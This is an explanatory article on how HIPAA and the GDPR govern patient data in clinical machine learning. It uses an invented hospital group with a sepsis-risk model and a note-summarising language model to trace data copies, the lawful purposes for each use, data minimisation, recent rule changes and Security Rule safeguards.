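# Patient data in clinical machine learning under HIPAA and GDPR: isolation, separate roles and controlled access

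## The two laws and the parts of a clinical AI system

Clinical machine learning is the use of programs trained on past data to help care for patients. Some of these programs use a patient's vital signs and blood results to estimate risks, such as sepsis or readmission to hospital within a month. Others are language models that draft visit notes or summarize long charts. A hospital needs patient records to build, test and use these programs, so health-privacy law applies at every stage.

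AI tools are already common in medical practice. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) polled 1,692 US physicians in January and early February and found that 72% of those who answered the question used at least one AI tool in their practice. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who did not know which tools their practice offered. About 28% used AI to generate chart summaries. The physicians expected AI to help with nearly everything on the association's list, and patient privacy was the only item where more of them expected harm than help.

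Most of the privacy rules for clinical AI systems come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) in the United States and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the European Union. GDPR covers all personal data, with stricter rules for health data. Hospitals face similar requirements under both laws, but the laws differ considerably in who else they apply to.

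### Whom the laws bind

HIPAA lists three kinds of *covered entity*: health plans, clearinghouses (firms that convert billing data from one format to another) and health-care providers. A provider is covered only if it sends health information electronically as part of a standard transaction, such as an insurance claim. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes and enforces the rules under the Act. Its *Summary of the HIPAA Privacy Rule* points out that using email is not enough to make a provider a covered entity, but filing claims through a billing service is.

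HIPAA also applies to companies that hospitals hire. A *business associate* is an outside person or firm that creates, receives, maintains or transmits patient information on a covered entity's behalf. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2020) includes data analysis and data processing in this work. Subcontractors also count as business associates, as do their own subcontractors. A business associate signs a business associate agreement with the hospital, and HHS can also penalise the associate directly.

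HIPAA binds only the kinds of entity it lists. In commentary reprinted in the law firm Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations*, HHS acknowledged that many other organisations handle identifiable health information, but said that its "jurisdiction under the statute is limited to" the listed kinds. When a patient downloads her chart into an app she chose, HIPAA therefore usually does not cover the copy in the app. Some other law still applies. HHS's *Breach Notification Rule* mentions similar breach notice duties, under the Federal Trade Commission, for vendors of personal health records.

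Three sets of HIPAA rules matter for AI systems:

- The Privacy Rule forbids a covered entity to use or disclose patient information unless the rule itself permits or requires it, or the patient authorises it in writing.
- The Security Rule, according to HHS's *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule*, requires "reasonable and appropriate" administrative, physical and technical safeguards for patient information in electronic form.
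- The Breach Notification Rule requires a covered entity to tell the affected patients, HHS and sometimes the media after a breach of unsecured patient information.

The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that processes personal data, whatever its industry. "Processing" means anything done with data, including storing or erasing them. *General provisions*, a copy of the regulation's opening articles from Luxembourg's data-protection authority (CNPD), defines the roles of controller and processor. A *controller* is the body that decides why and how to process the data, and a *processor* handles them on the controller's behalf.

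Under Article 3, the GDPR covers processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, wherever the servers are. It also covers organisations with no EU establishment if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor people's behaviour there. The patient's nationality is irrelevant, so an American tourist treated at a hospital in Dublin has GDPR rights against it, while an Irish tourist treated at a hospital in Ohio ordinarily does not.

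### What counts as patient data

*Protected health information*, or PHI, is health information that a covered entity or business associate holds or transmits, and that identifies a person or gives a reasonable basis for believing that someone could identify them. It must relate to the person's past, present or future health, their care, or payment for that care. The Security Rule applies only to PHI in electronic form, called ePHI.

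The GDPR uses a wider term, *personal data*, which covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, notes in *Health* that data concerning health are a special category of personal data. Neither law covers data that no longer identify anyone, but the two laws use different tests for this.

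HIPAA's definition of PHI and the GDPR's definition of personal data differ in whom they cover. A log entry showing that a particular nurse opened a particular patient's chart is PHI about the patient in an American hospital, but in a European one it is personal data about both the patient and the nurse. HIPAA also protects PHI for fifty years after the patient dies, while the GDPR covers only the living. This matters for a sepsis model because sepsis kills many of the people who get it, so a file of old cases will contain many patients whom HIPAA still protects and the GDPR does not.

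Both laws treat a model's predictions about a patient's health as patient data, which engineers can easily overlook. Recital 35 of the GDPR, as reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX, counts information on "disease risk" as health data, and HIPAA's definition includes information about future health. A sepsis score stored next to a record number is therefore patient data, just like the blood results it is computed from.

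### An invented hospital group

Larkfield Health is an invented hospital group, used here as an example for identifying each party's role. It has one hospital in Ohio and one in Ireland, each a separate company. The Ohio hospital bills American insurers electronically, while the Irish hospital files no claims in the American system. The Ohio company employs a small data-science team that looks after the models for both hospitals.

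Larkfield uses two AI systems. One is a sepsis-risk model, which scores every inpatient so that nurses can act before the infection worsens. In 2024, 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals used some form of predictive AI, according to the US government's health-technology office (ASTP, 2025). Each Larkfield hospital runs the model on its own servers in a *container*, a packaged program that has its own restricted view of files, processes and network but shares the host machine's operating-system kernel. The other system is a language model that summarises a patient's notes. An American vendor hosts it, and both hospitals send it notes over the internet.

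| Party | Role under HIPAA | Role under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio hospital | Covered entity | None, for patients it treats in Ohio |
| Irish hospital | None | Controller |
| Ohio company, when its data-science team works on Irish records | Covered entity; the copies it holds are PHI | Processor for the Irish hospital |
| Vendor of the language model | Business associate, for Ohio notes | Processor, for Irish notes |
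| Cloud company whose servers the vendor rents | Business associate, as a subcontractor | Processor, working under the vendor |

The Irish records in Ohio are the awkward case. When the Irish hospital sends records across for retraining, the GDPR still governs the work, because the processing belongs to the activities of an Irish establishment. But the Ohio company is a covered entity, and it now holds identifiable health information. On the wording of HIPAA's definition that information is PHI, whatever country the patients live in. One table on one server then falls under both laws. (The GDPR has further rules on sending the data out of the EU in the first place.)

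These roles can change with what each organization does. If the Ohio team began deciding for itself what to do with Irish records, the Ohio company would become a controller, alone or jointly with the Irish hospital. The vendor would also become a controller if it used Irish notes to improve its own products. If the Ohio hospital started selling video consultations to patients in Ireland, the GDPR would apply to it directly because it would be offering a service to people in the EU.

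How a model is deployed also affects who has a role under HIPAA. If Larkfield had bought the sepsis model from a software firm and run it without the firm's help, the firm would never have handled patient records and would have had no role under HIPAA. It would have become a business associate if its support engineers had been given routine remote access to live records.

### One record through the system

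*A Graphical Toolkit for Longitudinal Dataset Maintenance and Predictive Model Training*, a design study of software for managing hospital models, describes the usual order of work. Staff choose the data, construct variables from them, train a model and test it. They then put the model into use, monitor it and retrain it from time to time. A patient goes through these stages in a different order, because she encounters the finished model first and her data are used for training later.

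For example, a 67-year-old woman arrives at Larkfield's Ohio hospital with pneumonia. The hospital's electronic record system stores the original copy of her name, date of birth, record number, vital signs, test results and notes. Doctors, nurses and billing staff can look at this data in that system.

**Extraction.** Every fifteen minutes, a small program signs in to the record system under its own identity, called a *service account*, and copies the couple of dozen values that the sepsis model needs to a separate table. This creates a new copy of the data, which the data-science team opens but clinicians never do.

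**Model server.** The program inside the container receives her row of values and returns a risk score. The row arrives through an application programming interface (API), a fixed channel programs use to exchange requests and answers. The server only has to hold the row in memory for a moment, but depending on its configuration, recent requests may also remain on disk.

**Output.** The score goes back into the record system and appears on a nurse's screen. No additional people have seen the patient's data yet, but the score is a new piece of health information that the hospital now holds about her.

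**Logs.** The server has also written a line to its log. Engineers keep logs to trace faults, and a log detailed enough for that may well contain her values, her score and her record number. Such a log is another copy of her data, and systems staff who have no part in her care can read it.

**Monitoring.** To check whether the model still works, the data-science team has to compare its scores with what happened to the patients. So a monitoring table holds a patient's score next to her eventual diagnosis. This table can reveal more about her than the extract it came from, because it includes the diagnosis.

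**The summary.** On the patient's second day, a doctor asks for a summary of her notes. A program gathers the notes into a *prompt*, the text from which a language model works, and sends it outside the hospital to the vendor. HIPAA distinguishes between *using* PHI inside an organisation and *disclosing* it outside. Every earlier step, in the sepsis system, was a use, but sending the prompt is a disclosure. The Code of Federal Regulations defines disclosure to include "provision of access", so a vendor's engineer who reads a note on a screen has received a disclosure even if no file moves. The vendor and its cloud company are new parties, and the vendor may keep both the prompt and the summary in its own logs.

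If a patient's notes are too long to send whole, the system may split them into passages and store a numerical representation of each in a search index, often called a vector store, so that it can fetch only the relevant ones. This index is a further copy of the patient's data. Dhiman (2026), in *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings*, advises hospitals to treat it as ePHI and secure it accordingly.

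**Retraining.** Months after the patient has gone home, the data-science team exports a year of admissions to retrain the sepsis model. Her record is among them, in either the training set or the held-out evaluation set. *A Graphical Toolkit for Longitudinal Dataset Maintenance and Predictive Model Training* proposes software that refreshes models automatically whenever new data arrive, so her record can be reused without anyone making a new decision to do so. The new model may also *memorise* parts of its training records, so the model file itself may contain some of her data.

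Everyone in this story has followed ordinary practice, and her data now exist in as many as seven places besides the record system, not counting backups or the model itself. Dhiman notes that HIPAA long predates modern machine learning and does not directly address model training, vector databases or prompt logs. Dhiman thinks hospitals easily leave these stores out of their incident response plans because staff do not recognise them as holding ePHI. This is an engineer's judgement, not supported by a survey, but the path above makes it plausible because most of the copies come from routine engineering, and only those made for the summary follow from a clinician's request.

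An Irish patient's record would follow the same path, but GDPR uses different terms to describe it. Every step, including the extract taken every 15 minutes, would count as processing, and the Irish hospital would be responsible for it as controller. Retraining would send her record across the Atlantic.

### Purpose and protection

Rules about patient data are of two kinds, which people often confuse. Rules about *purpose* govern whether someone may use the data in a particular way, and rules about *protection* govern how the data are kept safe. HIPAA's Privacy Rule is mainly about purpose, and its Security Rule is about protection. The GDPR covers both in a single text.

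An organisation can satisfy one kind and break the other. The Privacy Rule allows a team to copy the Ohio patient's blood results without her written permission to calculate her sepsis risk, because this is part of treating her. If the team leaves the copy on a server with no password, it has failed to protect the data, even though its purpose was allowed. Conversely, suppose Larkfield encrypts its training table, logs every query and limits access to three named employees, who then use the table to build a commercial product for a drug company. The table is as secure as before, but that doesn't determine whether Larkfield may use its patients' records in this way.

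Both kinds of rule depend on authorisation. HHS explains that confidentiality under the Security Rule means that information is not available to unauthorised persons or processes, and "processes" includes programs such as Larkfield's extraction job. Someone at the hospital has to decide who and what is authorised, and for which tasks, before any access control can enforce that decision, and the control will enforce it even if it is wrong.

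HIPAA and the GDPR define a breach differently. HIPAA's definition starts from purpose. HHS presumes that any use or disclosure the Privacy Rule does not permit is a breach, unless the organisation can show a low probability that the information was compromised or one of three narrow exceptions applies. The GDPR's definition starts from protection, since CNPD's text defines a "personal data breach" as a breach of security that leads to loss, alteration, or unauthorised disclosure or access. If Larkfield used patient records for the drug-company product without permission, intrusion-detection software would not catch the misuse. Larkfield would have to presume a breach of its Ohio patients' records and either rebut the presumption or notify the patients. The same misuse of Irish records would be unlawful processing, but it would probably not count as a personal data breach because security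 had not failed.

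## Which uses of patient data are permitted, and how much data

Larkfield uses its sepsis model to score current patients, monitors the scores, and retrains the model on past admissions. Its data-science team also wants to publish a paper on how well the model works. All four uses involve much the same data, but under both HIPAA and the GDPR permission depends on the purpose, so each use needs its own legal justification.

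### How each law gives permission

HIPAA's Privacy Rule allows patient data to be used without the patient's authorisation for three broad purposes, as well as under some narrower exceptions. Groom Law Group's *Reproductive Health Care New HIPAA Restrictions Compliance Checklist* (2024) lists the three purposes as treatment, payment and health care operations. *Treatment* means providing, coordinating or managing care, including consultations and referrals between providers. *Payment* means billing, claims and checks on insurance cover. *Health care operations* covers many activities that keep a hospital running, including quality assessment, staff training, audits and general administration. HIPAA allows state law to be stricter, so a state statute on HIV results, for example, can prohibit a use that HIPAA permits.

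Under the GDPR, processing health data requires both a lawful basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9. Article 6 lists six lawful bases for processing any personal data, including consent, a contract with the person, a public task and the controller's legitimate interests. Article 9 bans the processing of health data and lists exceptions to the ban, so an Article 6 basis alone is not enough. It was less clear whether an Article 9 exception alone was enough until December 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice held in *ZQ v Medizinischer Dienst* that a body relying on the health-care exception must also satisfy Article 6. The case concerned a German medical service that had assessed one of its own employees.

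Article 6 of the GDPR requires the controller to have an adequate reason for processing personal data, and Article 9 accepts only a few reasons for processing health data. For example, a hospital company may have a legitimate interest in cutting its costs, but "legitimate interests" is not among the exceptions in Article 9.

Larkfield's Irish hospital is a company, so its Article 6 basis will probably be legitimate interests, which obliges it to weigh its own interest against the patient's. A public hospital would normally rely on its public task. The likely routes for the four uses are these:

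| Use of the sepsis model | HIPAA route in Ohio | GDPR exception in Ireland (Article 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring current patients | Treatment | Provision of health care |
| Monitoring the scores | Health care operations | Management of health-care services |
| Retraining | Health care operations, if the aim is to improve the hospital's own care | Management of health-care services, if retraining is compatible with the original purpose |
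| Publishable research | Authorisation, board waiver or limited data set | Scientific research, with extra conditions in Irish law |

### Scoring current patients

In Ohio, the score is part of treatment, so the hospital does not need the patient's signed authorization. In Ireland, the health-care exception covers diagnosis and care only if someone bound by professional secrecy handles the data or is responsible for its handling. A data scientist who can open the live extract must therefore work under a clinician's responsibility or owe an equivalent duty of secrecy.

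Hospitals sometimes think of asking patients to consent to the AI system instead. This is usually a mistake under the GDPR, which recognises consent only when the person can freely refuse it and lets her withdraw it at any time. A woman with pneumonia and a high fever is in a poor position to refuse anything, and the hospital would have to switch off her sepsis monitoring if she changed her mind. (Consent to the medical treatment itself is a separate matter, and she still has to give that.)

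Live scoring may also fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, which has no counterpart in HIPAA. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Whether a patient with early sepsis gets antibiotics tonight or tomorrow affects her significantly, so Larkfield's position depends on who decides. At present a nurse sees the score, looks at the patient and chooses whether to call a doctor. This keeps the hospital outside Article 22 as long as the choice is really the nurse's.

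The Court of Justice has read Article 22 broadly. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, about a German credit-scoring agency, it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives the score relies on it heavily. If nurses at the Irish hospital come to follow the sepsis score without examining patients, Article 22 could therefore apply even if the software has not changed. The article allows automated decisions based on health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest, so the hospital could not rely on the health-care exception that supports the rest of the system.

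In practice, nurses need the authority and time to overrule the score, and the hospital should count how often they do. If a ward has followed 3,000 alerts in a row, its staff are probably not really making the decisions.

Low scores are a harder case because they trigger no alert and nobody reviews them. They don't affect patients' care if nurses carry on with their ordinary observations. But if Larkfield saved staff time by observing low-scoring patients less often, the scores would determine who gets less attention, and most of those patients would never know.

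### Monitoring and retraining

HIPAA's definition of health care operations includes quality assessment and "outcomes evaluation", which closely describes model monitoring, provided that obtaining generalisable knowledge is not the primary purpose of any resulting study. The matching exception under the GDPR is the management of health-care services.

Hospitals often test a new model silently for some months before nurses can see it, scoring real patients and showing the scores to no one. Nobody's care depends on these scores, so the testing doesn't count as treatment, even though it looks like live prediction to an engineer. London's Royal Free hospital got into trouble for classifying the testing of an app as part of its patients' care. In Ohio, a hospital can count silent testing as health care operations instead, and should record that before the test starts.

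Retraining is less clearly permitted, because Larkfield has to fit it into a definition that HHS wrote with older kinds of quality work in mind. It fits well when the Ohio hospital retrains its model on its own admissions to catch more sepsis among its patients. It fits less well when the model's purpose is further removed from the hospital's own care. If Larkfield planned to sell the retrained model to other hospitals, it would be developing a product, which would be hard to justify as quality improvement. The same difficulty arises when a vendor wants to train its own products on a hospital's notes. If a buyer paid for the patient records themselves, HIPAA would nearly always require each patient's authorisation.

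The GDPR approaches retraining through *purpose limitation*. A controller must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not process them later in a way incompatible with those purposes. Article 6(4) lists what a controller should consider when it judges compatibility:

- how closely the new purpose relates to the old one;
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person;
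- how sensitive the data are;
- what the new processing could do to the person;
- what safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation, it has in place.

For the Irish sepsis records, the first two factors favour Larkfield. The hospital collected blood results to treat patients, and using them to improve the tool used to treat future patients is a closely related purpose that most people would probably expect. The third factor counts against Larkfield because these are health data. The last two depend on what the team does, and retraining inside the hospital on pseudonymised records is much easier to defend than exporting records to another continent.

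Larkfield's shared data-science team creates a problem that the drafters of HIPAA and the GDPR seem not to have foreseen. Irish records held in Ohio are PHI, so HIPAA requires a permitted purpose for using them, and the obvious one is the Ohio company's own health care operations. But if the company says it is using Irish records to improve its own care, it becomes a controller under the GDPR and needs its own legal basis. If it says instead that the work is purely for the Irish hospital, it remains a processor but weakens its claim to a permitted purpose under HIPAA. A lawyer might be able to resolve this, but it would be simpler to retrain the Irish model in Ireland, with Irish staff, and send no patient records.

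### Publishable research

HIPAA defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. Larkfield's proposed paper, on whether one sepsis model works equally well in two health systems, fits that definition, even though its database query may be identical to the one the team runs every month for monitoring. The two differ in aim, and an aim can change partway through, for instance when a routine check reveals something other hospitals should know. When HHS issued the original Privacy Rule in 2000, it advised hospitals to document such a change so that they could later show the earlier work had been a genuine quality study.

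The first research route is the patient's authorisation. It must state what information will be released, who will release and receive it, the purpose, and an expiry date or event. The patient may revoke it. Authorisation suits a trial with 200 volunteers but works badly for 20,000 past admissions, because some of those patients have moved, many have died, and the sickest are the hardest to reach. The people who sign would therefore be healthier on average than the people the model has to serve.

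A hospital can therefore ask an institutional review board or a privacy board to waive authorisation. The board must find that the use poses no more than minimal risk to privacy, which requires a plan to protect identifiers, a plan to destroy them as early as possible and a written promise not to reuse the data. It must also find that the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver or without PHI. The finding about PHI is an obstacle for machine-learning projects, because the board should refuse the waiver if the team could answer its question with data that identify nobody.

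A *limited data set* can be used without a waiver. The hospital removes sixteen kinds of direct identifier, including names, street addresses, telephone numbers and record numbers, but may keep dates, towns and postcodes. The dates are useful in sepsis research, where researchers want to know the season and how many hours passed between the first fever and the first antibiotic. The recipient signs a data use agreement promising not to identify or contact anyone in the data. A limited data set is still PHI, so the Security Rule applies to electronic copies that a covered entity or business associate holds.

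HIPAA also permits research on people who have died, and the hospital needs no board approval for it. The researcher must state that the study is solely about the dead. That restriction makes the option less useful for sepsis models, because a model trained only on people who died could not learn what distinguishes them from survivors.

The GDPR is more favourable to research, at least on paper. Under Article 5, further processing for scientific research is not incompatible with the original purpose if the controller applies the safeguards in Article 89, which centre on data minimisation. Researchers should use data that do not identify people if these are enough for the research, and otherwise pseudonymised data if those are enough. Under Recital 159, research broadly includes technological development and privately funded work, so a hospital could plausibly call even its retraining "research".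 The European Data Protection Board, in which the national regulators sit, issued its Guidelines 1/2026 on scientific research in April 2026, and the Irish hospital should check its protocol against them before relying on this broad reading.

The research exception in Article 9 also depends on EU or national law, and Ireland's is strict. Its Health Research Regulations of 2018 require the patient's explicit consent as a safeguard, even where consent is not the legal basis under the GDPR. A researcher who cannot get consent must persuade a national committee that the public interest in the study significantly outweighs the public interest in asking patients for consent. A 2021 amendment exempts certain low-risk reviews of past charts, mainly those done by people who work for the hospital that holds the charts. Larkfield's data scientists work for the Ohio company, so they may not qualify.

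Labelling a project "research" therefore has different effects in Ohio and Ireland. In Ohio, the team can no longer use the easier health care operations route. In Ireland, the label means the new use counts as compatible with the original purpose, but it also triggers a consent rule that doesn't apply to ordinary quality monitoring. Teams should choose the label that describes what they are doing, since a regulator can compare the project's title with its protocol and emails.

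### Minimum necessary and data minimisation

Even for a permitted purpose, HIPAA's minimum necessary rule requires Larkfield to make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to what the purpose needs. The rule's exemption for treatment covers *disclosures to* a health-care provider and *requests by* a provider. It does not mention *uses*, so it is narrower than clinicians and engineers often believe.

The exemption lets a Larkfield doctor send a patient's entire chart to a kidney specialist at another hospital. When the extraction job copies values for the sepsis model, that is a use rather than a disclosure, so the minimum necessary rule applies even though the purpose is treatment. Disclosing notes to the language-model vendor also helps with treatment, but the exemption doesn't cover it because the vendor is a software company, not a health-care provider.

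For uses inside the hospital, HIPAA bases access on role. The hospital identifies which staff need PHI, which categories they need and under what conditions. It can give doctors full charts if its policy justifies this, and most hospitals do. It can hardly justify giving full charts to a program that reads a fixed list of numbers every fifteen minutes.

The minimum necessary rule has other exceptions, including disclosures to the patient and anything the patient has authorised in writing. It does not apply to a study with signed authorisations, because the form already sets the limits. A study under a board waiver must still follow the rule, though the hospital may reasonably rely on the board's documents to decide how much data to release.

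Data minimisation under the GDPR is broader than HIPAA's minimum necessary standard. It requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. It has no exemption for treatment, so even a chart that an Irish hospital sends to a kidney specialist has to be proportionate. The principle covers collecting and storing data as well as using and sharing them, whereas HIPAA does not limit what a hospital records. The controller must also be able to demonstrate compliance.

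The principle also requires data to be "adequate", which is often overlooked. An engineer who removed the lactate result from the Irish model as a precaution, and so made it miss more cases, would violate the principle by using too little data, and could harm patients.

### Choosing the fields

Suppose the data-science team proposes twelve fields for the next version of the live model. A sensible review might end like this:

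| Candidate field | What the live model gets | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs from the last 24 hours | All of them | They change as an infection worsens |
| Lactate and white-cell count | Both | Doctors use them to judge sepsis |
| Recent surgery | Yes or no, with days since | Surgery raises the risk of infection |
| Date of birth | Age in years | The exact date adds nothing |
| Name | Nothing | It has no medical meaning |
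| Record number | A random request number | Only the extraction job needs to know whose score it is |
| HIV result | A flag for weakened immunity | Several conditions and drugs have the same effect |
| Antibiotic orders | Nothing | They show what a doctor already suspects |
| Nursing notes | Nothing for now | They contain far more than the model needs |
| Home postcode | Nothing | No one on the team can say how it would help tonight |
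| Insurer | Nothing | It concerns payment |
| Ethnicity | Nothing; monitoring only | The team needs it to check for unequal performance |

In several rows the team keeps the useful part of a field and drops the rest. The immunity flag, for example, gives the model most of the medical information without revealing that a particular patient has HIV. Setting the flag still requires reading the HIV result, but a program can do that inside the record system, so the result never enters the extract.

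Antibiotic orders are likely to be the most disputed data, because including them can improve the model's test scores. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model trained on the orders learns to reproduce that suspicion and scores well without giving anyone an early warning. Leaving the orders out is therefore good practice for both privacy and engineering.

Each purpose needs its own list of permitted data. For example, the live model can do without ethnicity, but the monitoring team needs it to check whether the model misses more cases among Black patients. Ethnicity is itself a specially protected category under the GDPR, so the Irish hospital needs an Article 9 exception for this monitoring too.

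Many data scientists would object that nobody can know in advance which fields are necessary. Machine learning is useful, in their view, because it finds patterns that experts did not think of. This objection has some merit, since doctors have been wrong about which signs matter. A rule that allowed only the fields they already trusted would build their mistakes into the model.

But the objection applies mainly to development, not to the live system. Larkfield can give the team a wider set of fields for a limited time, in a restricted environment, for the stated purpose of finding out which ones help. The wider set is arguably necessary for that purpose. The team then tests each field by removing it, retraining the model and measuring how much worse the model performs. As an invented example, suppose the full model detects 80 of every 100 sepsis cases at a false alarm rate that nurses will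 tolerate. Without lactate it detects 71, and without the postcode it still detects 80, so the team keeps lactate and drops the postcode. By the time the model reaches the ward, the team knows which fields it needs.

The test can miss important fields. Removing either heart rate or breathing rate alone may not affect the model's performance, because the two carry much of the same information. Removing both could severely reduce performance, so the team should test related fields in groups. A field that matters greatly to a few patients, such as the immunity flag, may also barely affect the average, so the team has to look at those patients separately.

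Some fields should never be included, even during development. A surname might well improve predictions slightly, because surnames correlate with ethnicity and ethnicity correlates with many other things, but nobody could explain to a patient why the hospital needed her name to measure her risk of infection. Neither law requires certainty that a field will help. HIPAA's standard is reasonable efforts and the GDPR's is necessity. A team that can honestly explain in one sentence how each field might help has made a fair start on meeting both standards.

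The same reasoning applies to the number of patients. The team can train on 10,000 admissions, then 20,000, then 40,000, and see where the improvement levels off. If it levels off at 40,000, Larkfield has no good reason to export the full ten-year archive. Sepsis affects a minority of patients, so the team may need a large number of admissions, but the hospital will be able to justify that number.

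The objection is stronger for the language model that summarises notes. Free text has no fields to remove, and a remark about a patient's drinking may explain her liver results. Larkfield can still limit which notes it sends. A summary for a doctor on the second day of a pneumonia admission rarely needs psychotherapy records from 2009.

### The Privacy Rule changes of November 2026

HHS has just amended the Privacy Rule. It proposed the changes on 21 January 2021, according to its *HIPAA Privacy Rule and Care Coordination*, and announced the final version nearly six years later. HHS published the rule on 19 November 2026, and it takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Covered entities have until 19 July 2027 to comply (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*)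 and extra time to revise some business associate agreements (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*).

Much of the rule concerns patients' access to their own records. A hospital will have to answer a request within 15 calendar days, down from 30, with one extension of up to 30 days if it explains the delay in writing. Patients already have a right to the records a hospital uses to make decisions about them, and a sepsis score on a nurse's screen is very probably such a record. Larkfield's Ohio hospital should therefore make sure it can retrieve old scores quickly and explain what they meant, which is harder if the team has since replaced the model twice.

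The rule also recognises personal health apps as a way for patients to receive their electronic records. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) notes that the rule distinguishes apps that mainly serve the individual from products that act for a health-care organisation. One company may sell both kinds, so the hospital has to know whether a request is made for the patient or for an organisation.

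The main change to permitted purposes is a new permission to disclose PHI without authorisation to social services agencies, community organisations and providers of home-based care. Gayed, who writes for investors and expects the change to help insurers, calls it the rule's "sleeper provision". The permission covers care coordination and case management for an individual patient. It would let the Ohio hospital tell a home-care agency that a sepsis survivor is coming home weak and needs daily visits, but not give the agency a year of admissions data to train a model, because that would not coordinate any one patient's care.

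The 2021 proposal would also have loosened the minimum necessary rule. In its summary of an April 2026 meeting, HHS's advisory committee on health data, NCVHS (2026), describes a new exception for disclosures to health plans for care coordination and case management. The exception would have covered work on individual patients but not population-wide work. In July, Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) still listed it only as something the final rule might contain. Hospitals that share data with insurers should check the final wording of section 164.502(b), which lists the exceptions to minimum necessary, before they relax their limits on disclosures. The exception would not affect the sepsis model, because none of the model's four uses involves sending an insurer an individual patient's data to coordinate care.

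### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws. Three of the proposed GDPR changes matter for clinical AI.

The first concerns the definition of personal data. Under the Commission's text, information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to let it identify the person, even if another organisation could. If the Irish hospital sent the Ohio team pseudonymised records and kept the key in Ireland, and the team could not identify anyone, the records would be personal data for the hospital but not for the team. The Court of Justice had already moved some way in this direction in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. In a joint opinion of February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the EDPS nevertheless urged legislators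 not to adopt the amendment, because they thought it would narrow the definition and weaken people's protection.

The Commission's second proposed change would state expressly that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest under Article 6, and would add an AI exception to Article 9. This would do little for the sepsis model, because the new exception is for developers who try to keep sensitive data out of their training sets but find some there anyway. They would have to remove it, or shield it if removal took disproportionate effort. Larkfield deliberately trains on health data, so it would still need the health-care or research exception.

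The third change would relax breach reporting. At present a controller must notify its regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The Commission would require notice only when a high risk is likely, and would allow 96 hours. Losing a file of sepsis scores with names attached would probably still require notice, while losing an encrypted laptop would not.

EU member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification of the rules on data protection, privacy and cyber reporting. This position is a negotiating mandate, and the amendments can become law only when the European Parliament and the Council adopt the same text. Until then, the Irish hospital's 72-hour deadline still applies.

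## What security the laws require, and which controls supply it

HIPAA and the GDPR both require security proportionate to the risk, and they leave the hospital to choose its measures and justify them. Neither law requires a hospital to run its models in containers, buy a particular firewall or use any other specific product. A "HIPAA-compliant" container may help Larkfield comply, but it is not enough on its own.

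When a hospital chooses security measures, HIPAA's Security Rule requires it to consider its size, complexity and capabilities; its technical infrastructure; the cost of the measures; and the probability and seriousness of the risks to ePHI. The GDPR's list is similar, but it includes the "state of the art", so protection that was adequate in 2016 may be inadequate now. The GDPR also requires the hospital to consider risks to people's rights and freedoms. If a thief could copy a file of 40 HIV results, an Irish hospital must consider how the theft might harm those patients, as well as the risk to its servers.

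### The Security Rule, beginning with risk analysis

Section 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(A) of the Security Rule requires an "accurate and thorough assessment" of the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of ePHI. The other safeguards depend on this *risk analysis*, because a hospital cannot show that a measure is reasonable for a risk it has not assessed.

HHS recommends that organisations identify where their ePHI is and how it enters, moves through and leaves their systems. For Larkfield's AI systems, that means finding every copy of the pneumonia patient's data, including those in the extract table, the logs, the monitoring table and the search index. The security team then works out what could go wrong with each copy, how likely that is, how much harm it would do and what to do about it.

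Suppose 60 systems staff can read the sepsis server's log, which contains patient record numbers and scores. Anyone who stole one of their passwords could read it too. The team could stop logging record numbers, delete entries after 14 days and restrict access to five engineers. The team would then document the remaining risk and who accepted it.

Many hospitals rank risks by grading likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. A rare event that exposes every patient (1 × 5) then gets the same score as a frequent nuisance (5 × 1), so the team should look at the worst cases separately.

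The administrative safeguards in section 164.308 take up much of the rule. The hospital must reduce the risks it found to a reasonable level, name a security official, train its staff, punish those who breach policy and regularly review records of system activity. It also needs backups and a plan for emergencies. Larkfield's plan should set out what nurses do when the sepsis scores stop arriving.

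Section 164.310 covers physical safeguards for buildings, workstations and storage media. For example, if the Ohio company rents a server to retrain the model, it must remove the ePHI from the disks before anyone else can use them.

The technical safeguards in section 164.312 are access control, audit controls, integrity, authentication and transmission security. Access control applies to "persons or software programs", so the extraction job's service account needs approved access rights, as a nurse does. Integrity means nobody has improperly altered or destroyed the data. An intruder who changed heart rates in the extract table could delay a patient's treatment without disclosing anything about her.

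The Security Rule also concerns why data is used. Section 164.306(a)(3) requires protection against reasonably anticipated uses and disclosures that the Privacy Rule forbids. If Larkfield can foresee that someone will be tempted to use the monitoring table for a commercial product, it has a security duty to guard against that, even if the person is an employee with a valid password.

### Required and addressable measures

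Every *standard* in the Security Rule is mandatory. Most standards have more detailed *implementation specifications*, which HHS labels either "required" or "addressable". A hospital must carry out the required ones, such as risk analysis, data backup and a unique identifier for each user.

Under section 164.306(d)(3), a hospital must assess whether an "addressable" measure is reasonable and appropriate in its own setting. If it is, the hospital must adopt it. If it is not, the hospital must document why, and adopt an equivalent alternative if one is reasonable and appropriate. The hospital therefore cannot treat "addressable" as meaning optional, as people often do.

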